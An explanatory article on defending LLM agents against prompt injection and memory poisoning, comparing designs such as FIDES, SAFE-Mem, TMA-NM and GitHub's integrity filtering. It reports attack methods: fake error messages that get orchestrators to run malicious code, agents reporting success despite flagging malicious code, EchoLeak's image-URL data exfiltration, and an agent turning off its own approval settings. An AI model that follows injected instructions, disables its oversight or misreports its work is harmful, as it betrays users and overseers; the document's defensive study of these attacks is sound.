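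People who approve many actions may still be paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Letting the agent run and interrupting it when needed is a sensible way to supervise a long coding task whose mistakes can be undone. It would not help with Bob's invoice, because the money could be gone before the user noticed.

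A system should also be careful what it infers from past approvals. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a lasting preference. If a user has approved 20 payments in a row, the agent should not conclude that it may make the next one without asking.

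Fatigue also makes approval during a task less robust. An attacker whose text triggers harmless approval requests can wear the user down before a dangerous one appears. The attacker then chooses when the user has to decide, which gives them some of the control that non-malleability is meant to prevent.

### Asking before the agent reads anything

An agent can avoid this by asking the user its questions before it opens any untrusted content. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask the user to approve a whole plan at once, including ACE, which asks for one decision on its abstract plan instead of approval for each step. People seem to examine plans more closely than individual actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections may be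 about quality rather than safety, though.

Approving a plan to pay Bob doesn't supply his account number, so the agent has to ask for it separately. COBRA asks for missing values while writing the plan. In Zingrillo and colleagues' tests, it asked for clarification in 20 of 22 cases where the request lacked a necessary value, and asked no unnecessary questions in 11 cases where the request was complete.

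The researchers then had a simulated user answer COBRA's questions in 11 tasks, each with and without an attack. Without an attack, COBRA completed 10 of the 11 tasks when the user supplied the missing value, but stopped without completing any when the user told it to use the value on file. No attack succeeded with either answer. COBRA can therefore make good use of a value the user provides, but the experiment didn't test whether real users would provide the right one.

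With Bob's invoice, many users would probably copy the account number from the email. COBRA would then treat the attacker's number as if it came from the user and write it into the limits that are supposed to protect the payment. The question should therefore ask for a number from another source, such as an earlier bank statement or a phone call to Bob.

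## Executor agents, their reports and shared memory

An executor can itself be an agent, with its own model, tools and conversation history. Developers usually call a planner that directs such agents an orchestrator. To pay Bob's invoice, the planner might ask a mail agent to find the email and a payments agent to send the money. The mail agent chooses which emails to open and how to describe them, so the planner has only the mail agent's report about the invoice.

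### What passes between planner and executor

A planner and an executor agent can influence each other through four channels, and each needs its own label or limit.

| Channel | What should travel with it | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|
| The task handed down | The label of everything the planner had read when it wrote the task | The executor treats the task as the user's own request |
| The rights handed down | A list of permitted actions, none of which the planner itself lacks | The executor has broad permissions that rarely change |
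| The report sent back | The join of the task's label and the labels of everything the executor read | The planner reads plain text from a trusted colleague |
| Shared files and memory | The label of each entry's sources, saved with the entry | A later agent finds the entry with no record of its origin |

*AGENTKERNEL* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes much of the right-hand column as normal practice. Agents identify themselves with names they chose, and messages between them arrive as unlabeled text.

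The mail agent's report on Bob's invoice should be labeled untrusted, because the mail agent has read the email. Without that label, a planner that reads the report is exposed to the email's content as if it had opened the email itself, but with less indication that the content is untrusted.

### Hijacking an orchestrator

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked teams of agents through the agents' reports. They tested the open-source frameworks AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT with two OpenAI and two Google models from 2024. The attacker controlled only a file or a web page.

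In the simplest attack, the user asks to see the contents of a file. The planner sends a file agent to read it, but the attacker has written a fake error message in the file, stating that the file can be viewed only by running it. The file agent reports this error, and the planner tries to fix it by telling a code agent to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

The attack exploits the planner's need for status reports. A planner chooses each step based on whether the previous one failed, so it acts on error messages even if it would ignore instructions in a document. The file agent passes on the attacker's text as a report on its own progress.

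Attacks that started from a web page succeeded in 45% to 64% of attempts on average, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator. Success rates for individual combinations of model and orchestrator ranged from 2% to 100%. Older prompt injections almost never worked on the same systems. GPT-4o never ran malicious code when the user asked for it directly, yet teams using GPT-4o ran the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of the web attacks. These models are old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the contrast shows that a model's refusals in conversation do not protect a team built from it.

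One possible defence is to have a model check whether each agent's next step fits the user's request. The fake error defeats this check because running the file looks like a reasonable way to show its contents. To reject the step, the model would need evidence that the error was false, but the report doesn't show that an attacker wrote the error message. Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that an attacker can fool any model, including a guard model, that decides from the text alone whether something is a command.

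One agent's correct judgement did not always stop the attack. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported success to the planner, which then ordered the agent to run the code. A planner can also treat a refusal as an ordinary failed step and work around it. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file agent wrote some instead and a third agent ran it.

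ControlValve, which Mallick and colleagues compared with Kaer, sets a firmer limit through its initial policy. If the user has only asked to view a file, that policy can leave out the code agent. ControlValve still did not stop every attack in that comparison.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (September 2026) found similar weaknesses in a team of six agents. Attacks that spread from one agent to the rest succeeded 28% of the time, and direct attempts to hijack the orchestrator's task succeeded 16% of the time. Other attacks sent sensitive work to an agent without the necessary safeguards, or stopped the orchestrator from ending a compromised job.

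*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) found that orchestrators accepted one agent's result without checking it against another's in 78 traces, or 53.1% of those it examined. The category is broad and counts failures, not successful attacks. In one example, the orchestrator planned four searches, ran none and answered from its existing knowledge. Requiring several agents to agree would help only if they used different sources.

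### Isolated executors

Some systems run each executor in its own sandbox so that a malicious one cannot interfere with the others. In *ACE* (February 2026), Li, Mallick and colleagues showed that sandboxes are not enough by attacking IsolateGPT, in which a central manager model calls apps one at a time and reads their raw output.

In their example, a user wants to compare fares from two taxi apps, one of which is malicious. In one attack, the malicious app's output made the manager report an inflated price for the honest app. In another, the malicious app returned a false warning that all fare calculators were involved in crime, and the manager gave up before calling the honest app. The apps never communicated directly but were connected through the manager's conversation history.

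ACE removes this connection. Its planner writes the plan from the user's request alone, and ordinary code then passes data between isolated workers. Each worker receives only what its app needs, and no output can change the plan. ACE stopped every attack in two tests of prompt injection, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, and scored above 80% on a set of tool-use tasks.

With Bob's invoice, ACE could pass the account number from a mail worker to a payment worker without showing it to the planner. Like other systems with fixed plans, it has no way to verify that the number is Bob's or to adapt when a step fails. If a planner needs to read reports and respond to them, those reports must be labeled.

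### Labels on reports

*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) tested whether a message keeps its label when it passes between agents. One agent read an untrusted instruction and passed it to a second agent with a separate history. The message kept its label when it went through the monitored channel, and the system blocked the second agent's critical call. The protection would not cover a paraphrase sent through an unmonitored channel, such as a shared notes file outside the system.

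A digital signature cannot replace the label. If the mail agent signs its report, the planner can verify that the report came from the mail agent, but not whether an attacker's email influenced it.

*SafeFlow* (2026) propagates labels through every message between agents and every retrieval from memory. An action blocked by a label can proceed only if an explicit rule confirms that the task needs the action and that its target is authorised. A model's explanation cannot lift the block, so the mail agent cannot make its report trusted by writing that it has verified the invoice.

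Labeled reports bring back label creep. Once the planner reads an untrusted report, the monitor blocks the payment. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a temporary child agent. The child starts with a copy of the planner's history, reads the email and drops to a lower level. It then returns one value from a fixed set, and the system discards the rest of its history. The planner's history and level do not change.

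APPA, built at Archestra, completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks across its test settings, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. However, a child agent that has read a hostile invoice can still return a false value from the permitted set. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore treat trusting the value as a separate decision, called endorsement.

Discarding the child does not undo its actions. If it has already paid Bob, the planner might pay him again. APPA keeps one log of completed actions for the planner and all its children, so a policy can forbid a second payment. But the log records an action only when the tool reports success, so a lost confirmation could still lead to a second payment, as with COBRA.

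### Which agent should read the email?

Most designs trust the planner and give the untrusted content to executors. Bhattarai and Vu, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, propose the opposite in their Trinity architecture. Trinity's planner reads emails, documents and web pages, but it cannot run privileged tools and can only propose actions from a fixed list. A "command gate", written in ordinary code, checks each proposal against a policy, and a privileged worker carries out the approved ones. The worker never receives the original email, only labeled summaries or extracted fields.

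| | Trusted planner | Trinity |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads Bob's email | An executor that cannot pay | The planner |
| Who chooses the steps | A planner that has seen only trusted input | A planner that the email may have influenced |
| What the design protects | The sequence of steps | The boundary between permitted and forbidden actions |
| What the attacker can still do | Supply a false payee or amount | Make the planner propose any payment the policy allows |
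| Where endorsement happens | When a report reaches the planner or a value reaches the payment tool | Each time the gate accepts a proposal |

Trinity is better suited to tasks that depend on what the agent reads. For example, if the task is to pay Bob only if the invoice matches the order, the planner can read both documents, compare them and change its plan if something is missing. Trinity guarantees that no output from the model can cause an action the policy denies, even if an attacker completely controls the planner.

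That guarantee depends heavily on the policy. If the gate allows any payment under £500, an instruction hidden in Bob's invoice could make the planner propose ten such payments. A trusted planner that had ordered one payment would make only one, even without a rule against repetition. Biba's invocation rule forbids a low-integrity planner from calling a high-integrity worker, so every approval by the gate is an exception to that rule and needs a good reason.

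Some of the example policies look too weak for this. One requires the user's confirmation before the agent reads confidential data if its most recent input was untrusted. An attacker's email would stop triggering that rule once the planner had opened a trusted file. The example labels, in ascending order, are untrusted, internal and confidential, and they mostly rank data by secrecy. Data may flow from a lower label to a higher one, so the labels alone would not keep the account number in Bob's email away from an internal payment system.

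If the worker uses a language model, a summary from a compromised planner could carry the attacker's instructions to it. Passing the payee, account number and amount in separate fields would be safer. Bhattarai and Vu set targets for future tests, including no forbidden actions and a loss of less than 10% in task completion, but they do not report results.

### Rights that can only shrink

Either arrangement is safer if executors have few rights. In AgentKernel, an agent that wants to create a child agent must ask the kernel, which is trusted code outside the model. The kernel checks that the child's rights are a subset of the parent's. If Sᵢ is the set of rights held by the i-th agent in a chain of delegation, then

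Sₙ ⊆ Sₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ S₀.

The kernel also limits the length of the chain and makes the child's credentials expire no later than the parent's. Revoking the parent's credentials revokes those of all its descendants. The limits are in signed credentials, so a carelessly written policy further down the chain cannot add rights that an earlier agent lacked.

For Bob's invoice, the planner could let the mail agent read email and do nothing else.

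This limits the damage but does not restore integrity. Agents further down the chain have fewer rights, but their reports can still influence the agents above them. The mail agent cannot pay anyone, but it can tell the planner which account to pay. The attack on orchestrators worked the same way, since the file agent did not need permission to run code if it could get the planner to give the job to an agent that had it.

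AgentKernel may make this worse by giving messages from agents with verified identities more initial trust than messages from unknown sources. A verified mail agent can still relay an attacker's text, so the integrity level of its report should depend on what the agent read.

Combining rights by intersection can also be too strict. When several skills form one workflow, Zou and colleagues give the workflow only the rights that all the skills share. If a mail skill may only read email and a payment skill may only contact the bank, a workflow that uses both could do neither. A system could instead let each step keep its own rights and use labels to control what passes between steps.

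### When memory outlives the session

Restarting a planner clears its conversation history but leaves its saved notes. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets an agent to store content that steers its actions in a later session.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run that combined a poisoned report with shared memory. The user asked a team of agents to restore a memory file from a backup. The backup contained an instruction to delete another file, disguised as routine cleanup. One agent read the backup and reported its contents. The orchestrator passed them to a second agent, which wrote them into memory, read them back and deleted the file. The experimenters had set up one of the agents to pursue the attacker's goal, but no other part of the system checked the instruction. The poisoned memory was still there after the next session.

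Saving a label with each note would help, but agents usually rewrite what they save. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that labels can get lost when models paraphrase or combine their inputs. It adds that harmful memories become harder to remove once agents have passed them on. A tamper-evident format can reveal that someone has changed an entry, but not that the entry was harmful from the start.

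AgentKernel labels each saved item separately, so that one web page does not taint everything an agent learned in a session. It works out which parts of the conversation support an item and looks for the least restrictive label that still supports it. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write text that blurs the boundaries between sources, causing an item to be labelled as more trusted than it should be.

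### Origin-bound authority

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, uses "laundering" for ways of hiding a memory's untrusted origin. There are three:

- The agent summarises an attacker's text, and the summary looks like the agent's own note.
- A trusted tool returns content that the attacker supplied, such as an account number that an agent copied from Bob's email into an accounting program.
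- The attacker plants the same claim in several places, so that the copies seem to confirm one another.

Louck's system, TMA-NM, records where each item came from when the agent saves it to memory. Its monitor determines this from the channel the item arrived through and ignores any claims in the text about its origin. Items from the user or a trusted tool may authorise actions, the agent's own notes may inform the agent but not authorise actions, and untrusted items may do neither. A note based on an untrusted page stays untrusted however the agent rewrites it, and a tool's output is untrusted if any of its inputs were. This applies the idea of non-malleability to memory.

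If a value in a consequential action comes from an untrusted memory, TMA-NM allows the action only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user authorises that exact action. The authorisation names the tool, the value and the amount, and can be used only once. Two sources are independent only if they have separate identities and administrators and do not draw on the same data.

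Louck compared five approaches on eight models from six companies. The table shows the percentage of attacks that led to the attacker's action.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 |
| Judging each memory by its content | 0 | 68 |
| Tracking links between a memory and its sources | 0 | 47 |
| Labels within one session only | 84 | 68 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 |

All five approaches allowed every legitimate action that had the required confirmation. The session-label version represents CaMeL and FIDES but assumes that everything in memory is clean, whereas Costa and colleagues' planning loop also labels stored data that a tool may have changed. A deployment that applied those labels to its memory could do better than the table suggests.

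TMA-NM also worked with Mem0, a memory system in commercial use that rewrites what agents save. Attacks succeeded in 50% of runs without TMA-NM and in none of 96 runs with it. An exhaustive computer check found no violation in a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. Louck extends the argument to larger systems partly by hand.

The two-source rule depends on the sources being independent. An attacker who controlled one source never succeeded, but one who controlled two independent sources succeeded 67% of the time. Requiring three sources stopped that attack. When the attacker controlled two sources that shared a provider, the attack got past a simple count of sources 67% of the time but never got past a monitor that compared the providers.

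If a saved note gives Bob's account number, the two sources could be the user's supplier register and a confirmation from the bank. They would confirm that the account is Bob's, but not that the user owes him anything. A poisoned note could therefore still cause another payment to Bob unless the agent also checked for an unpaid order.

TMA-NM protects actions but mostly not answers, so an untrusted memory can still bias a recommendation, although the system shows where the memory came from. TMA-NM does not cover memory shared between agents.

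### SAFE-Mem: different uses for the same memory

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, protect answers as well as actions. Their system splits memories into single claims and gives each claim three labels. Its kind is what the claim would do if the agent accepted it, in the order

description < attribute < preference < rule < permission.

A description only reports what a source stated, while a permission changes what the agent may do. The claim's authority is the strongest kind its source can establish, and its scope is the set of people that authority covers. The user's own words can establish a permission, but a web page or an email can establish only a description. SAFE-Mem uses each claim at the lower of its kind and its authority:

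level = min(kind, authority).

The agent may retrieve a claim only if the claim's level is high enough for the user's request. If the request goes beyond a description, the claim's scope must also cover the person concerned. The agent could therefore answer "What account number did Bob's email give?" from a saved claim. If it tried to use that number in a payment, SAFE-Mem would refuse the call, because an identifier taken from memory must be at least an attribute. This check does not cover a number that the agent has just read in an email, so the agent also needs protection within the session.

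The researchers tested SAFE-Mem on MPBench, a memory-poisoning benchmark. An attack counted as successful if the agent's answer endorsed or acted on the planted claim. Recall is the percentage of items the user asked the agent to remember that the agent could later repeat.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, TMA-NM | Attack success, SAFE-Mem | Recall, no defence | Recall, TMA-NM | Recall, SAFE-Mem |
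|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 26.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 75.9 | 9.6 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.8 | 2.4 | 6.2 | 79.5 | 9.6 | 85.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 71.5 | 2.4 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 41.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 78.3 | 2.0 | 83.1 |

TMA-NM's recall is low because the researchers withheld every memory derived from external content, whereas Louck's design lets such memories inform an answer. Attacks succeeded 39.4% of the time against a version closer to Louck's design, which checked only security-relevant values. Louck's design does not try to stop most of these attacks because they change answers rather than actions.

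When attackers adapted to SAFE-Mem with forged signatures, fake requests to remember something and other rewrites, the success rate of attacks against it rose by at most 1.4 percentage points. Repeating a claim did not help against SAFE-Mem either. With five paraphrased copies of each claim, attacks succeeded at most 7.5% of the time, compared with 68.1% against A-MemGuard, which looks for agreement between memories.

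Scope matters when several people share a memory. In a test on medical records, one user planted reasoning that led the agent to look up the wrong patient for other users. The agent wrote code for the wrong patient in 72.4% of cases, but SAFE-Mem blocked all of it from running. Without its scope check, 44.4% of the attacks succeeded. Giving each user a separate memory also stopped the attacks, but it removed 71.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, compared with 2.0% for SAFE-Mem.

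The user can still give an attacker's claim authority by accident. SAFE-Mem raises a claim's level when the user explicitly asks the agent to keep it, up to the kind that the request names. If Bob's email contains an attacker's account number and the user tells the agent to remember the payment details in that email, the agent may later treat the number as something the user vouched for.

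## Labels in deployed products and known breaches

Researchers usually test these systems with labels they have chosen carefully, but in a product, developers have to label each tool themselves. In May 2026, Microsoft added a version of FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, and announced it in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). The feature is still experimental and works only in Python.

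### How a developer uses FIDES

The developer labels the data that tools return and sets limits on the tools that act. For Bob's invoice, the code might look like this:

```
@tool
async def read_email(message_id: str) -> list[Content]:
    email = await mailbox.get(message_id)
    return [
        Content.from_text(email.sender_address, additional_properties={
            "security_label": {"integrity": "trusted",
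                               "confidentiality": "private"}}),
        Content.from_text(email.body, additional_properties={
            "security_label": {"integrity": "untrusted",
                               "confidentiality": "private"}}),
    ]

@tool(additional_properties={"accepts_untrusted": False})
async def send_money(account: str, amount: float) -> dict: ...
```

The first tool returns the sender's address and the body as separate items, so each has its own label. If everything a tool returns has the same integrity, the developer can set it once for the whole tool with `source_integrity`. The `accepts_untrusted` setting stops the payment tool from running once the agent has read anything untrusted. Another setting limits how sensitive the agent's context may be when a tool sends data out.

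FIDES runs as middleware, code the framework executes before and after every tool call to check and update labels. Microsoft's documentation describes three ways to handle a violation.

| Mode | What happens | When Microsoft suggests using it |
|---|---|---|
| Block (the default) | The tool does not run, and the agent gets an error | In production |
| Approval | The user sees the tool's name and the label that caused the problem, and can override the block | In interactive use and testing |
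| Dry run | The tool runs, and the developer checks the log for calls that FIDES would have blocked | When adding FIDES to an existing agent |

Microsoft's main example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub and can also read files and post public comments. In a bug report, an attacker instructs the agent to read a file of secrets and post its contents. The model follows these instructions, and FIDES lets the agent read the file. But the file tool labels the contents private and the comment tool accepts only public context, so FIDES blocks the comment.

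The example is less strict than Microsoft's description of it. According to the release post, the agent cannot comment while any untrusted content is in its context, but the example code limits the comment tool only by confidentiality. In the same example, another tool with no integrity limit runs in an untrusted context, so an attacker could probably still dictate a public comment as long as the agent had read nothing private.

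For Bob's invoice, the result depends on what FIDES checks. By default, it hides the email's body in a variable that only a quarantined model can read, as the research version does. Suppose the agent passes the account number to the payment tool as a variable. According to the release post, a tool that refuses untrusted data will not run if any of its inputs came from an untrusted source, so FIDES would block the payment. But according to the documentation, FIDES checks the label of the context, which would still be trusted because the planner never read the email. If that is the only check, the money could go to whatever account the email gives. Developers should test this case before letting an agent make payments.

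### What happens when a developer forgets a label

Narisetty and colleagues write that a forgotten label in the deployed version of FIDES defaults to trusted. Microsoft's release post confirms that a tool without a label counted as trusted and public, and in it Microsoft asked developers whether to choose a stricter default. The undated documentation gives untrusted and public as the default for unlabeled tool results. Microsoft may have changed the default after the release, in which case the criticism was correct but is now out of date.

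The documentation has two other rules that could apply. Suppose a developer forgets to label a tool that fetches web pages, and the user types in a page's address.

| Rule in the documentation | Integrity label of the page |
|---|---|
| An unlabeled tool result gets the default label | Untrusted |
| A tool with no declared labels passes on the combined label of its inputs | Trusted, because the address came from the user |
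| A content item with no label counts as the developer's own data | Trusted |

The second rule makes sense for a tool that only transforms its input, such as a text summariser, but it is dangerous for a tool that fetches new data, because a user can type a page's address without knowing what the page contains. Setting `source_integrity` on every tool that fetches data avoids the ambiguity.

Microsoft calls the combination of untrusted and public "secure-by-default", but this is true only for integrity, because public is the least restrictive confidentiality label. If a developer forgot to label a tool that reads bank statements, FIDES would let the agent post the user's balance in a public comment. In a separate article about adding labels to existing tools, Microsoft suggests treating results as private whenever a tool requires authentication, which would be a safer default here too.

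### Why labels are hard to get right

Narisetty and colleagues argue that assigning labels is the trusted base of the approach, meaning that every other protection depends on it. A monitor cannot detect a wrong label. If someone labels an attacker's email as trusted, the monitor will correctly apply the policy for trusted data and let the payment through.

Different parts of the same email can need different labels. Even if the sender's address is authenticated, the sender chose the name displayed beside it. If Bob's address is labelled trusted, that means only that the email came from his account, not that he wrote it or that the agent should do what it says. Bank statements also mix sources, because the bank records the amount of each payment but the payer often writes the reference. A single label for the whole statement would mark either a stranger's text as trusted or the bank's own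 figures as untrusted.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests basing labels on boundaries that already exist, such as the role attached to each message or the website a text came from. These labels are easy to apply but often too coarse. For example, a shop's product descriptions and its customers' reviews come from the same website, so they would get the same label.

*SPIDES* (2026), a system for browser agents, labels individual parts of a page instead. To reduce the labeling work, it gives an unlabeled part the label of the nearest labeled part that contains it. If a shop labels its product page trusted and forgets to label the reviews separately, the reviews are mistakenly treated as trusted too.

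GitHub worked with Microsoft to add labels to its MCP server, which connects agents to GitHub. When a developer turns this on, the server labels files and issues (bug reports and discussions) from public repositories as untrusted and public, and those from private repositories as trusted and private. The trust label is based on who can write to the repository rather than who wrote the text. This fails when an employee copies a customer's complaint into a private issue, because the customer's words are then labeled trusted. The same happens when a user pastes someone else's text into a request.

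Most other servers provide no labels, so Microsoft has published a gateway that can add them. For each tool, someone has to define the format of its results, write a function that passes labels from arguments to results, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft also suggests a cheaper method based on hints that tools can already include about their own behaviour:

- The agent may always use a tool that only reads data and has no contact with the outside world.
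- If a read-only tool does contact the outside world, the agent may use it only when all its arguments are public.
- A tool that can destroy something may always require the user's approval.

The tool's provider writes the hints, so a malicious provider could label a file-deleting tool as read-only, and a careless one could do so by mistake. The hints are therefore useful only for tools from providers that the developer trusts. For other tools, the developer has to set the limits.

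Labels can also change or disappear between sessions. Microsoft warns developers that restoring a saved session from an untrusted source amounts to accepting untrusted input. Someone who controls the storage could change a message's recorded role to make their own text look like the user's. *Flowsh* keeps a label with each file and gives unlabeled files a configurable default, so if that default is trusted, an unlabeled file from a stranger is trusted too.

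### GitHub removes untrusted content before the agent reads it

GitHub has a stricter design for Agentic Workflows, which runs agents on jobs such as sorting issues and updating documentation. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that each job has a minimum integrity level. A gateway removes anything below that level from a tool's results before the agent sees them.

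| Level | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged changes and commits on the repository's main branch |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Content from users with no history in the project |
| Blocked | Content from users the maintainers have blocked, which the agent never sees |

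This is essentially Biba's strict integrity policy, whereas FIDES admits untrusted data and then restricts what the agent can do. GitHub's reference monitor only compares sets of tags, without interpreting them. Separate components called guards assign the tags, using rules for each source of data. This keeps the monitor small but moves the difficult decisions into the guards.

The default minimum for public repositories is "approved". GitHub's reference documentation adds that private repositories have no automatic filter.

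The filter suits a code-editing agent, which may need to read only merged work. It gives much less protection to an agent that has to read bug reports from strangers. That agent needs a low minimum, so its safety depends on GitHub's other precautions, such as a sandbox, a network firewall and limits on what the agent can output. A mailbox with the same filter would either hide Bob's invoice from the agent or show the agent the whole email, including any hidden instructions.

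Maintainers can raise an individual item to "approved", a form of endorsement, by adding a tag that the workflow recognises or, if they turn the option on, by reacting to the item with a thumbs-up or a heart. Reactions are convenient, but a maintainer who uses a thumbs-up just to agree with a comment may unintentionally endorse it for an agent.

A reaction counts only if it comes from an account with a high enough level, but for tags, GitHub's published procedure checks only whether the item has one, not who added it. One of GitHub Next's examples uses "triaged" as an approval tag. Suppose a sorting agent can read strangers' bug reports and add that tag. An attacker's report could instruct the agent to add the tag, and other agents would then receive the report as approved content. The attacker would control the endorsement, which non-malleability is supposed to prevent. Maintainers can avoid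 this by choosing an approval tag that no agent has permission to add.

GitHub Next also acknowledges that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can write approved content, and that the system tracks secrets but does not yet stop them from leaking between repositories.

### A leak between repositories

Researchers have demonstrated that coding assistants connected to GitHub can leak private data, in an attack Microsoft describes in its article on labels. An attacker opens an issue in a public repository and asks for information from a private one. The agent works on behalf of a user who can read both repositories, so it fetches the private data and posts it as a public comment.

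Separating the planner from the tools that carry out its steps does not help here. The user may read the issue, read the private repository and post the comment, so a monitor that checks each call by itself would allow all three, even though the combination causes harm. Microsoft's policy blocks the comment because the context is by then both untrusted and private, and such a context may not write to a public channel. An agent that works only with public repositories, or only with private ones, is not interrupted.

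### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, sent data out without any suspicious tool call. Copilot can read a user's email and documents. According to Dongol, an email instructed Copilot to include an image in its answer and to put the user's data in the image's web address. When the program displaying the answer fetched the image, the request delivered the data to the attacker's server.

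The user's private data flowed unchecked through Copilot's answer to an outside server. A monitor that checks only tool calls would have missed this, because the agent just wrote a reply. The program that displayed the reply acted as an executor, although nobody had treated it as one. Limiting the agent to its usual actions would not have helped either. Dongol notes that Copilot includes such images in its answers even without an attack, so the attack breached confidentiality without any unusual action.

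To close this flow, a system has to check the answer before displaying it. Microsoft's article proposes treating links to any host outside an approved list as public channels. An answer that draws on private email could then include images only from approved hosts. Willison recommended much the same thing in his original dual-LLM proposal, two years before EchoLeak. The list has to be short, because an approved site that forwards requests to other addresses would reopen the leak.

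An agent that pays Bob's invoice correctly could still leak the user's balance. A hidden instruction in the email could get the agent to add an image to the payment confirmation, with the balance in the image's URL.

### The settings file that controlled approvals

GitHub Copilot's agent mode, which edits code and runs commands, normally asked the user for approval. According to Dongol, a security flaw catalogued as CVE-2025-53773 let an attacker use a comment in a source file to instruct the agent to turn off these requests and then run a command. The agent could do this because it had permission to write to the settings file that controlled approvals.

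In this attack, information flowed unchecked from an untrusted comment to the monitor's own configuration. The monitor therefore failed Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamperproof. The attack also broke Biba's rule on modification, because the agent had low integrity after reading the comment but could still change the configuration, on which every later approval depended.

The most direct fix is to prevent the agent from editing such settings. If the agent sometimes has a good reason to edit them, each change should require an approval that the settings cannot turn off. A developer using FIDES could also stop the file-writing tool from running in an untrusted context, but this works only if the comment is labeled untrusted. GitHub's server labels comments in private repositories as trusted, so FIDES would allow the edit there. A rule that protects the settings file by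 name does not depend on the comment's label.

Kurmi (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity, reports that in June 2026 attackers used a compromised contributor's account to add malicious configuration files to one of Microsoft's repositories. The files stole credentials when a developer opened the repository in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in response.

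The coding tools treated files from the repository as configuration and ran the code they specified, so the attackers did not need to manipulate a model. GitHub's integrity levels would not have flagged the files if they were on the main branch, because everything there gets the highest level. A coding tool can prevent such attacks by refusing to run a repository's configuration until the user approves it.

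### An attack on the package that contains the monitor

The code that checks labels can itself come from an attacker. On 17 November 2026, someone uploaded two unauthorised versions of Agent Framework, the package that contains FIDES, to PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. Both versions stole credentials, and their targets included those for Microsoft's Azure cloud and GitHub's build system (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*).

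According to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), the malicious code ran every time Python started in an affected installation, even if the program never used Agent Framework. Both versions were gone from PyPI within an hour of the first upload, but developers download the package about 41,000 times a week. Microsoft took the project's repository offline as a precaution and still had no date for restoring it on 25 November.

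FIDES could not have stopped this theft because the malicious code did not go through the agent's tool calls. Developers who had pinned version 1.26.0, the last safe release, would not have received the malicious versions automatically.

For an agent that pays invoices, this is a reason to keep the bank credentials out of the process that runs the agent. A separate payment service could hold them and enforce its own list of payees and spending limits. Malicious code in the agent's process could still request payments to listed payees, but it could not steal the credentials from that process or pay a new account.

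## Comparing the designs by proof and by adaptive attack

Designers have mostly tested their own systems, using labels, policies and attacks they chose themselves, so their scores are a poor guide to which design is safer. Proofs and adaptive attacks allow a fairer comparison. A proof can cover every possible attack, but only on a simplified agent. In an adaptive attack, the attacker learns from each failure. This method can test a working agent, but only against the attacks that the attacker finds.

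### Relative integrity

Dongol published a proof-based test called relative integrity in November 2026. Every agent that pays the amount stated on an invoice fails classical integrity, so classical integrity cannot separate good designs from bad ones. Relative integrity compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content. The reference agent still reads that content as data, so it takes the payee and the amount from an invoice. An agent passes if everything an attacker can make it do is something the reference agent could also do with the same trusted inputs, perhaps after reading different untrusted content.

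The formal definition works on runs. For a run τ, TE(τ) lists the trusted inputs the agent read and the effects it caused, in order. Effects are the tool requests that the monitor allowed. T(τ) lists the trusted inputs alone. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay Bob's invoice, the agent pays £480, and the user then sends "cancel". This gives

TE(τ) = [task, pay(Bob, £480), cancel]

T(τ) = [task, cancel].

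The invoice appears in neither list because it is untrusted.

Let O be the agent under attack and V the reference. O has relative integrity if, for any two of its runs τ₁ and τ₂ with

T(τ₁) = T(τ₂) and TE(τ₁) ≠ TE(τ₂),

the reference V has runs ρ₁ and ρ₂, from corresponding starting states, with

TE(ρ₁) = TE(τ₁) and TE(ρ₂) = TE(τ₂).

Corresponding states have the same memory and trusted inputs but may have different emails waiting to be read.

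The condition on τ₁ and τ₂ identifies cases where something other than the trusted inputs, normally the attacker's content, changed what the agent did. An agent would pass if it paid both Bob and an attacker, Mallory, regardless of what the invoice said, because no attacker controls this bug. An agent would fail if its model's own random choices made it misbehave, even if no attacker was involved.

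The definition compares whole sequences because order can matter. If an attacker delays the payment until after the user cancels, the inputs and effects are the same as they would be without the delay, but their order is different. A reference that never pays after a cancellation could not produce that order, so the agent fails.

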